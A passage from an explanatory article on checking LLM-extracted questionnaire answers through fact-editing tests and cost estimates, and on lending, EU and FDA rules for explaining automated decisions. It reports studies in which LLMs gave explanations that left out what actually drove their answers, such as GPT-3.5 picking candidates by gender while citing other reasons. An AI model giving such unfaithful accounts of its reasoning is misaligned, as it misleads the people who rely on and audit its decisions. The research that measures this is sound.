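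Separate calls may also cost less than the number of requests suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch sent 4.9 times as many requests but paid only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Most of the money goes to reasoning about each criterion, which the models do in either format, and some providers charge less to reuse an opening that many prompts share. Long records can make separate calls much more expensive. When Wornow and colleagues screened patients with GPT-4, separate prompts cost almost eight times as much because each one repeated the clinical note. Placing the note before the question would let a provider reuse the note as part of the shared opening. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts put the criterion first, so Luna's provider almost never reused the text.

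### Edit one fact and ask again

A more direct way to learn what an answer depends on is to change one fact in the text and ask all the questions again. The answer about that fact should change, and the others should stay the same. In an invented example, the heart clinic takes 100 letters that report pain at rest, an earlier heart attack and an abnormal tracing. The table shows how often each answer changes.

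| Edit to the letter | Pain at rest | Earlier heart attack | Recent normal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (asked again) | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pain comes on only with exercise | 91% | 2% | 3% |
| The heart attack was the father's | 14% | 95% | 2% |
| The tracing was normal | 22% | 2% | 96% |

The extractor usually detects the edited fact. But the two edits also change its answer about pain in 14% and 22% of letters, although the sentence about pain is unchanged. Without any edits, that answer changes in 3% of letters. Both edits make the patient seem less ill, so the answer about pain partly reflects how ill the patient seems. With a weight of 1.5 for pain at rest, the explanation would then attribute a large change in the score to a symptom whose description hadn't changed.

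Running the same edits with joint and separate prompts helps locate the cause. If the 14% and 22% fall to about 3% with separate prompts, the answers were influencing one another. If they stay the same, the rest of the letter is influencing the answer directly, and separating the questions won't help.

If an edit changes the sentence about pain but leaves "unstable angina" in the summary, the letter still supports the extractor's old answer. Some facts also can't be changed without changing others. A patient who never had a heart attack probably wouldn't be taking the drugs prescribed after one, so a letter that removes the heart attack but still lists those drugs would be odd. Someone with medical knowledge should read at least a sample of the edited letters.

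### Comparing causes with stated reasons

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this idea into a formal measure. They studied explanations that LLMs write in free text, not answers to a fixed questionnaire. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

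For a question $x$ and a concept $C$ in it, such as gender, the causal concept effect is

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\ \|\ P(Y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{C}'$ is the set of other values the concept could have, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question after changing the concept from its current value $c$ to $c'$, and $P(Y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. An edit that lowers the probability of yes from 0.9 to 0.5 has an effect of 0.51, while one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.85 has an effect of 0.01.

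The explanation-implied effect is the probability that the LLM's explanation cites the concept as a reason, averaged over the original and edited questions. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across all the concepts in the question. It is high when the LLM cites the concepts that influence its answers and leaves out those that don't.

GPT-4o lists the concepts, edits the questions and judges which concepts each explanation cites. The researchers collect 50 replies to each version of a question. Because 50 replies alone give noisy estimates, they use a statistical model that pools information across similar concepts. The next table shows the results for 30 questions about social stereotypes, adapted from the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), and 30 from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. The brackets contain 90% credible intervals.

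| LLM | Faithfulness on BBQ | Faithfulness on MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, which are all old now. The individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, a young woman has collapsed and denies being underweight. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers most (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

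A faithfulness score can also be high when the explanations rarely mention an influential factor. One BBQ question describes a rich man and a low-income man who are helping with a bake sale, and asks which is generally incompetent. For GPT-3.5, the men's tasks had an effect of 0.37 and their wealth had an effect of 0.28. Its explanations cited the tasks every time and wealth only 2% of the time, yet its faithfulness score on this question was 0.72. Anyone who uses the measure should therefore look at the separate effects as well as the correlation.

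An explanation built from a questionnaire can't omit a reason in this way, because the contributions cover every answer. It can still name the wrong fact, but the editing table checks for that directly, without a second LLM to interpret it.

Tests like these need many LLM calls. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested three LLMs that decided whether two database records describe the same thing and explained the decision in the same call. The explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Methods that change the records and check whether the decision changes were more trustworthy but took much more computation. Using the LLM's own explanation to choose which changes to try first reduced that computation by up to a factor of ten. For a questionnaire, one can use the final classifier's weights to make this choice.

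### A test protocol and its cost

The next table gives the estimated number of LLM calls for ten questions and 1,000 texts. A joint prompt needs one call per text, and separate prompts need ten.

| Test | Failure it detects | Calls, joint | Calls, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run in each format | Answers that differ between joint and separate prompts | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Same prompts again | Random variation | 1,000 | 10,000 |
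| Questions in reverse order | Answers that depend on earlier answers | 1,000 | – |
| Every question reworded | Answers that depend on the phrasing | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| An opinion added to the text | Answers that follow a suggested verdict | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| One fact edited for each question | Answers that ignore their own fact or follow another | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| **Total** | | **15,000** | **140,000** |

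The editing test requires the most LLM calls because each text needs ten edited versions, and the LLM must answer all ten questions about each version. Using an LLM to write the edits adds another 10,000 calls. The added opinion can be a fixed sentence, such as "I think this patient can wait", so it doesn't require an LLM to write it.

Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $0.37 per 1,000 separate calls with Luna and about $4.12 with Gemini. At those prices, the 140,000 separate calls would cost about $50 with Luna or $580 with Gemini. Their prompts averaged only about 2,400 tokens, so long medical records would cost more. Using a random sample of 100 texts would cut the number of calls and their cost to a tenth and still reveal serious faults. If editing one fact changes an unrelated answer in 10% of those texts, the standard error of that rate is three percentage points.

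The repeated run should come first, because every other result is compared with it. If 5% of answers change when the input stays the same, a rewording that changes 6% probably has little effect of its own. Setting the sampling temperature (how randomly the LLM chooses its words) to zero makes answers more stable, but Gemini and DeepSeek still changed some of their verdicts at that setting. Averaging repeated answers reduces random variation but not systematic error. Sunkavalli found that repeated scores from the same LLM agreed well with each other but differed from human scores.

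When joint and separate answers differ by more than random variation, the test doesn't show which are right. To find out, people should answer the questions themselves for a sample of the texts where the two formats disagree. If the hospital then changes the format, it should also retrain the final classifier.

If the added opinion changes the answers even with separate prompts, the extractor is responding to the opinion itself. The hospital could remove sentences that state such opinions before extraction, or ask about them explicitly in an eleventh question, "Does the doctor describe the case as urgent?" The opinion might still affect the other answers, so the hospital would have to repeat the test.

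The results apply only to the LLM version that produced them. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average essay score shifted in all five, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Scoring the same 20 essays three times with each version was enough to detect four of the five shifts with a probability of at least 0.86, but the smallest shift required about 100 essays. With ten questions, the same check on 20 texts takes 60 calls per version if the questions are asked together and 600 if they are asked separately. Yes/no answers contain less information than a score out of 1,000, so a questionnaire may need more texts to detect a shift of similar importance.

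## Legal duties to give reasons in lending, medicine and the EU

A lender that runs all of these tests may still have to explain a refusal to the applicant. The applicable law determines what it must explain. The table shows the main duties relevant to the systems in the earlier sections.

| Law | Who owes the explanation | To whom | What it must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | The lender | The refused applicant | The specific principal reasons |
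| General Data Protection Regulation, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | The organisation that makes an automated decision | The person it concerns | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The organisation that uses a high-risk system | The person it affects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 520(o) (US) | A software developer that wants an exemption from device regulation | The health professional | Enough to review the basis of a recommendation independently |

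### Choosing the principal reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in US lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. A lender that refuses an applicant has 30 days from receiving a complete application to either give its reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). Section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires the lender to give the principal reasons and to be specific. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

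An LLM's bare verdict of "at risk" would therefore not be enough. A list of weighted answers contains more than the lender needs, so the lender has to choose which answers to report. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, explains how in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender must accurately describe factors it actually scored and include every principal reason. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A ten-question classifier can meet this standard easily, but SafetyAnalyst's 415 effects would need grouping first.

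The CFPB accepts reasons chosen by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. The lender then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. For a linear final classifier, these shortfalls are the contributions against the average from the heart clinic example, with the average taken over either group. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. Contributions against "all no" might not give similar results, because they change when someone rewords a question.

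The rule doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The factor's connection to repaying a loan also doesn't have to be clear to the applicant. For example, the CFPB gives "age of automobile" as a valid reason.

A lender that decides on an incomplete file can't give "incomplete application" as the reason. Suppose the extractor answers "unknown" to a question about employment, and the program codes this as 0.5, which pushes the applicant over the limit for denial. The lender then has to name employment as the factor, even though it knows nothing bad about the applicant's job.

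### A refusal based on a misread letter

Suppose a lender has an LLM read each applicant's documents and answer four questions. The final classifier adds up the weights of the yes answers, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 2.0. One applicant encloses a letter explaining that her brother missed two car payments last spring and that she has been helping him. The LLM mistakenly attributes the missed payments to her.

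| Sub-question | Weight | Answer | Yes among all applicants | Contribution against all | Yes among narrow passes | Contribution against narrow passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment in the past year | 1.2 | yes (wrong) | 15% | 1.02 | 10% | 1.08 |
| Debt payments above 40% of income | 1.0 | yes | 30% | 0.70 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Under a year in present job | 0.6 | no | 25% | −0.15 | 35% | −0.21 |
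| Income varies from month to month | 0.5 | yes | 40% | 0.30 | 65% | 0.18 |

Her score is 2.7, so the lender refuses the loan. Both of the CFPB's methods rank the late payment as the main reason. They rank different reasons second because most applicants who narrowly passed also have heavy debts, so debt hardly distinguishes her from them. The lender could avoid choosing between the two rankings by listing all three yes answers.

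The first reason in the notice is false. With the correct answer, her score would have been 1.5 and she would have received the loan.

The CFPB's comments don't address this case, but their wording suggests that the notice complies. The reasons must describe what the lender scored, and this lender did score a late payment. The explanation is faithful to the decision even though it is untrue of the applicant. If the lender noticed the mistake and listed only debt and variable income, both reasons would be true of her, but the notice would break the rule by omitting the principal reason for the refusal. Her lawyer could argue that "late payment" doesn't describe the factor accurately, because there was no late payment, only an LLM's misreading of a letter. That argument seems weaker, since it would also make a notice unlawful whenever a clerk had misread a file.

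Leakage, by contrast, would break the rule in principle. If the extractor answered yes because the letter sounded anxious or contained mistakes in English, the principal factor was the letter's style, which the notice doesn't mention. Neither the applicant nor the lender could tell this from the notice. The evidence would have to come from tests such as editing one fact and asking again.

A false but faithful reason is useful to the applicant because she knows what to dispute. She can write back that she has never missed a payment, and a loan officer can correct the answer and rerun the classifier. If the notice had listed only her debts, she would have paid them down while the mistake stayed in her file. However, the notice rule doesn't require the lender to reconsider. The right to dispute errors in a credit report doesn't help either, since the report is correct and the lender's LLM made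 the error when it read her letter.

The lender could make such mistakes easier to find by quoting in the notice the sentence that the extractor cites for each answer, though the rule doesn't require this. The quotation might not show what produced the answer, but the applicant would see at once that the sentence was about her brother.

Human review changes which reasons the lender has to give. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. If the score is borderline and the officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. A lender therefore can't use the classifier's contributions to explain a decision that a person made on other grounds.

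### Withdrawn circulars and a gap in the bank guidance

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders must still give specific reasons when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons. In a second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) said that lenders that use AI may not tick reasons on its sample form that don't accurately describe the case.

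The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders that use complex models must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule on notices is unchanged. The circulars had explicitly stated how the rule applies to AI, which gave lenders guidance and applicants a document they could easily cite.

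Banks also have guidance on managing the risk of errors in their models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a new version with two other regulators on April 17, 2026. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC says the new guidance replaces the 2011 version, is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and sets no enforceable standards. The guidance covers model testing, validation and monitoring, but excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing quickly.

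In an LLM questionnaire, the guidance covers the final classifier, because a logistic regression fitted to past loans meets its definition of a model. It doesn't cover the extractor, which is generative AI. A bank that only followed the guidance would therefore validate the regression, which anyone can already inspect, but not the extractor, which misread the letter. If the bank replaced the regression with a hand-written rule, such as refusing anyone with three yes answers, the guidance would probably not cover that step either, because its definition of a model excludes rules with no statistical basis.

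Despite the exclusion, regulators' general expectations about risk management still apply to banks' use of generative AI, including LLMs, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The regulators also plan to formally ask banks for information about their use of it. The Financial Express reported in June 2026, in *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, that regulators were already questioning banks but not yet prescribing what banks should do.

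### What "actually applied" means in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Having a person approve the result doesn't necessarily avoid the restriction. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The law firm Arthur Cox explains the case, which involved the German credit agency SCHUFA, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Under this ruling, a firm that sold scores based on an LLM's answers could be making the decision, even though the lender sends the refusal.

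Under Article 15, people subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court stresses that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

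*ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, a post on the privacy blog datenschutz notizen, quotes the central passage of the ruling. The person can require a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be faithful, since a plausible account of a procedure the company didn't use would not meet this requirement. The Court also held that a complex formula is not enough by itself, and suggested that telling people how far the result would have changed with different data might be enough.

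A table of weights might therefore fail as an explanation, but the lender could easily turn it into one that works. For the applicant with the misread letter, the lender could write that it would have approved the loan if she had made no late payments, or if her debt payments had been at most 40% of her income (a score of 1.7). A steady income alone would not have been enough, since her score would still have been 2.2. Four yes/no questions have only 16 possible combinations of answers, so the lender can check every alternative.

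The procedure actually applied also includes the step from text to answers. The lender should presumably explain that an LLM read the applicant's letter and what it answered, but can't explain why the LLM confused her with her brother. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this explanation, because the case wasn't about an LLM. There is some reason to think it would, since the ruling requires an intelligible account, not the algorithm. The applicant only needs to know that the system recorded a late payment to challenge that record.

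Article 16 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. This right seems to cover an LLM's false answers about a person, since a stored "yes" to a question about someone's late payments looks like personal data. Article 22 lets people contest an automated decision and have a human intervene when the legal basis for the decision is a contract or consent.

A lender may not want to reveal its questions and weights, because competitors could copy them and applicants could tailor their letters to fit. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the Court's ruling that a company relying on trade secrets must disclose the information to the relevant authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Telling an applicant which changes would have reversed the decision reveals much less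 than listing all the weights.

### The AI Act and its new dates

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision.

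A questionnaire seems well suited to this duty. The lender can explain that an LLM answered the questions, a regression turned the answers into a score, and an officer made the decision. It can then list the answers that contributed most to the score. But it should also say what the officer considered, because those answers explain only the score.

The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. It doesn't include deciding who is liable for a car accident, and nothing in it obviously covers refusing a chatbot prompt. Medical software can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, but Article 86 doesn't refer to that category.

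The AI Omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act, came into force on July 27, 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it postpones most of the duties for high-risk systems in Chapter III of the Act. These include designing a system so that its users can interpret the output and a person can oversee it. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products.

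It is less clear whether the starting date for Article 86 has changed. The article is in Chapter IX, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the general starting date of August 2, 2026 still applies to provisions without their own dates. Read literally, this means people already have the right to an explanation. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027. A cautious lender would answer requests now, especially since the GDPR may require much of the same information.

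### Reasons for the doctor, not the patient

US device law approaches explanations from another direction. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, but section 520(o) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or in general, such as notes and clinical guidelines.
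3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition resembles a duty to explain, but it gives patients no rights, and a developer that can't meet it may still sell the software as a regulated device. The FDA interprets the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The revision is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It keeps the requirement for independent review, which comes from the statute.

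CHiLL reads the text of X-ray reports, so it would be more likely to meet the first condition than a classifier that reads the X-rays. The heart clinic's three-question classifier seems to do well on the fourth, because the cardiologist can compare each answer with the letter and see how much it contributed. She would still need to know where the weight of 1.5 came from, including which patients the clinic trained the classifier on and how well it performed on others.

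A questionnaire would be less likely to qualify for the FDA exemption if it used probabilities or risk ratings that a doctor can't check, or if it had too many answers to review in the time available. The FDA considers time-critical decisions unsuitable for a similar reason, so a classifier that sorts emergency patients might not qualify.

The test depends on what the developer intends the software to let doctors do, not on whether they do it. Software could therefore meet the fourth condition even if reviewing the answers rarely led to a better diagnosis, as with the dermatologists in Furby and colleagues' study.

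### Readable questions that stand in for protected traits

A reason can be true, faithful and specific and still be discriminatory. ECOA prohibits discrimination on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds. A lender's questions can separate applicants on these grounds without mentioning them. "Does the applicant have income other than wages?" separates many pensioners and people on benefits from everyone else, and "Is there a gap of six months or more in the work history?" probably picks out more mothers than fathers.

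A linear final classifier makes such effects easy to measure. Suppose 30% of women and 10% of men have a gap in their work history, and a yes to the question about gaps adds 0.8 to the risk score. The question then raises women's average score by 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.16 relative to men's. The differences for all the questions add up exactly to the difference between the two groups' average scores, so the lender can see which questions cause it. Individual notices can't reveal this pattern, because "gap in employment" would be an accurate reason for every woman who received it.

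The calculation can't show whether the answers are equally accurate for both groups. Checking whether the extractor misreads letters by non-native speakers more often requires comparing its answers with people's answers, separately for each group. Restricting the classifier to approved concepts, which made the insurance classifier less accurate, doesn't solve this problem, because a protected trait can still affect how the model reads the text.

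To measure differences between groups, a lender needs to know or estimate who belongs to each. The EU's Omnibus makes this somewhat easier by extending the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). In the US, lenders often estimate applicants' race or sex from other data. Some asked the CFPB to confirm that they could continue, but it declined to add that confirmation to its April 2026 rule.

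That rule also changed which proxies are unlawful. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be discriminatory if it hurt a protected group disproportionately, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The CFPB concluded in its final rule that ECOA doesn't support this test and removed it, effective July 21, 2026. A neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if it functions as a proxy that someone designed or applied with the intent to advantage or disadvantage a protected group.

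Under this rule, a lender that asks about gaps in employment because they predict missed payments is probably safe, even if it refuses more women as a result. A manager who chose the question in order to refuse women would be breaking the law. The answer is less clear when an LLM proposes the question and a program keeps it because it improves accuracy, as in the credit-risk method of Butler and colleagues. No one intended to discriminate at first, but if the lender later measures the effect on women and keeps the question, a court might see that as evidence of intent or as an ordinary business decision. The CFPB left courts to decide what evidence is sufficient.

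Opponents of the change told the CFPB that the effects test was especially important for AI models, where intent is hard to prove. The bureau replied that facially neutral policies can still be unlawful proxies, and that liability for effects could burden AI developers and discourage models that expand access to credit. Both points could be true, but treating proxies as unlawful offers little protection against a proxy that nobody chose deliberately.

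US lenders can still face claims based on the effects of their questions. NCLC notes that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims for loans secured on a home, including home equity lines of credit, the type of loan in Butler and colleagues' data. Some state laws also allow them for other loans.

The new rule faces lawsuits and may not last. Fair-lending groups and two analytics firms sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the parties will file arguments until January 12, 2027. Two other organisations sued in Massachusetts on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). On November 12, Perera's *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (2026) reported that the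 bureau had urged the Washington judge to uphold the rule.

If the groups win, lenders may still escape liability for what they did in the meantime. ECOA protects anyone who follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that this would limit most claims to future conduct, although courts' interpretation of "good faith" here is uncertain. A lender that had measured a large effect on women and done nothing might have more trouble showing good faith.

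### No documented deployment

No public record appears to exist of a lender, insurer or hospital feeding an LLM's answers to fixed sub-questions into a small final classifier to make regulated decisions about real people. The closest cases are the confidential biomedical project behind ICE-T, the cancer study inside a German hospital's network and the pilot with eight claims adjusters, but none is documented as a system in routine use.

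Regulators have not approved or rejected this design in any of the rules and guidance above. Some developers cautiously suggest that it helps with compliance, as Butler and colleagues do with their sample credit explanation.

According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC expects that banks "may consider expanding" their use of generative AI to important financial decisions, and lists a lack of explainability among the obstacles. This forecast doesn't describe any particular system, but lenders rarely publish their scoring models, so a lender could already be using a classifier built from an LLM's answers without outsiders knowing.
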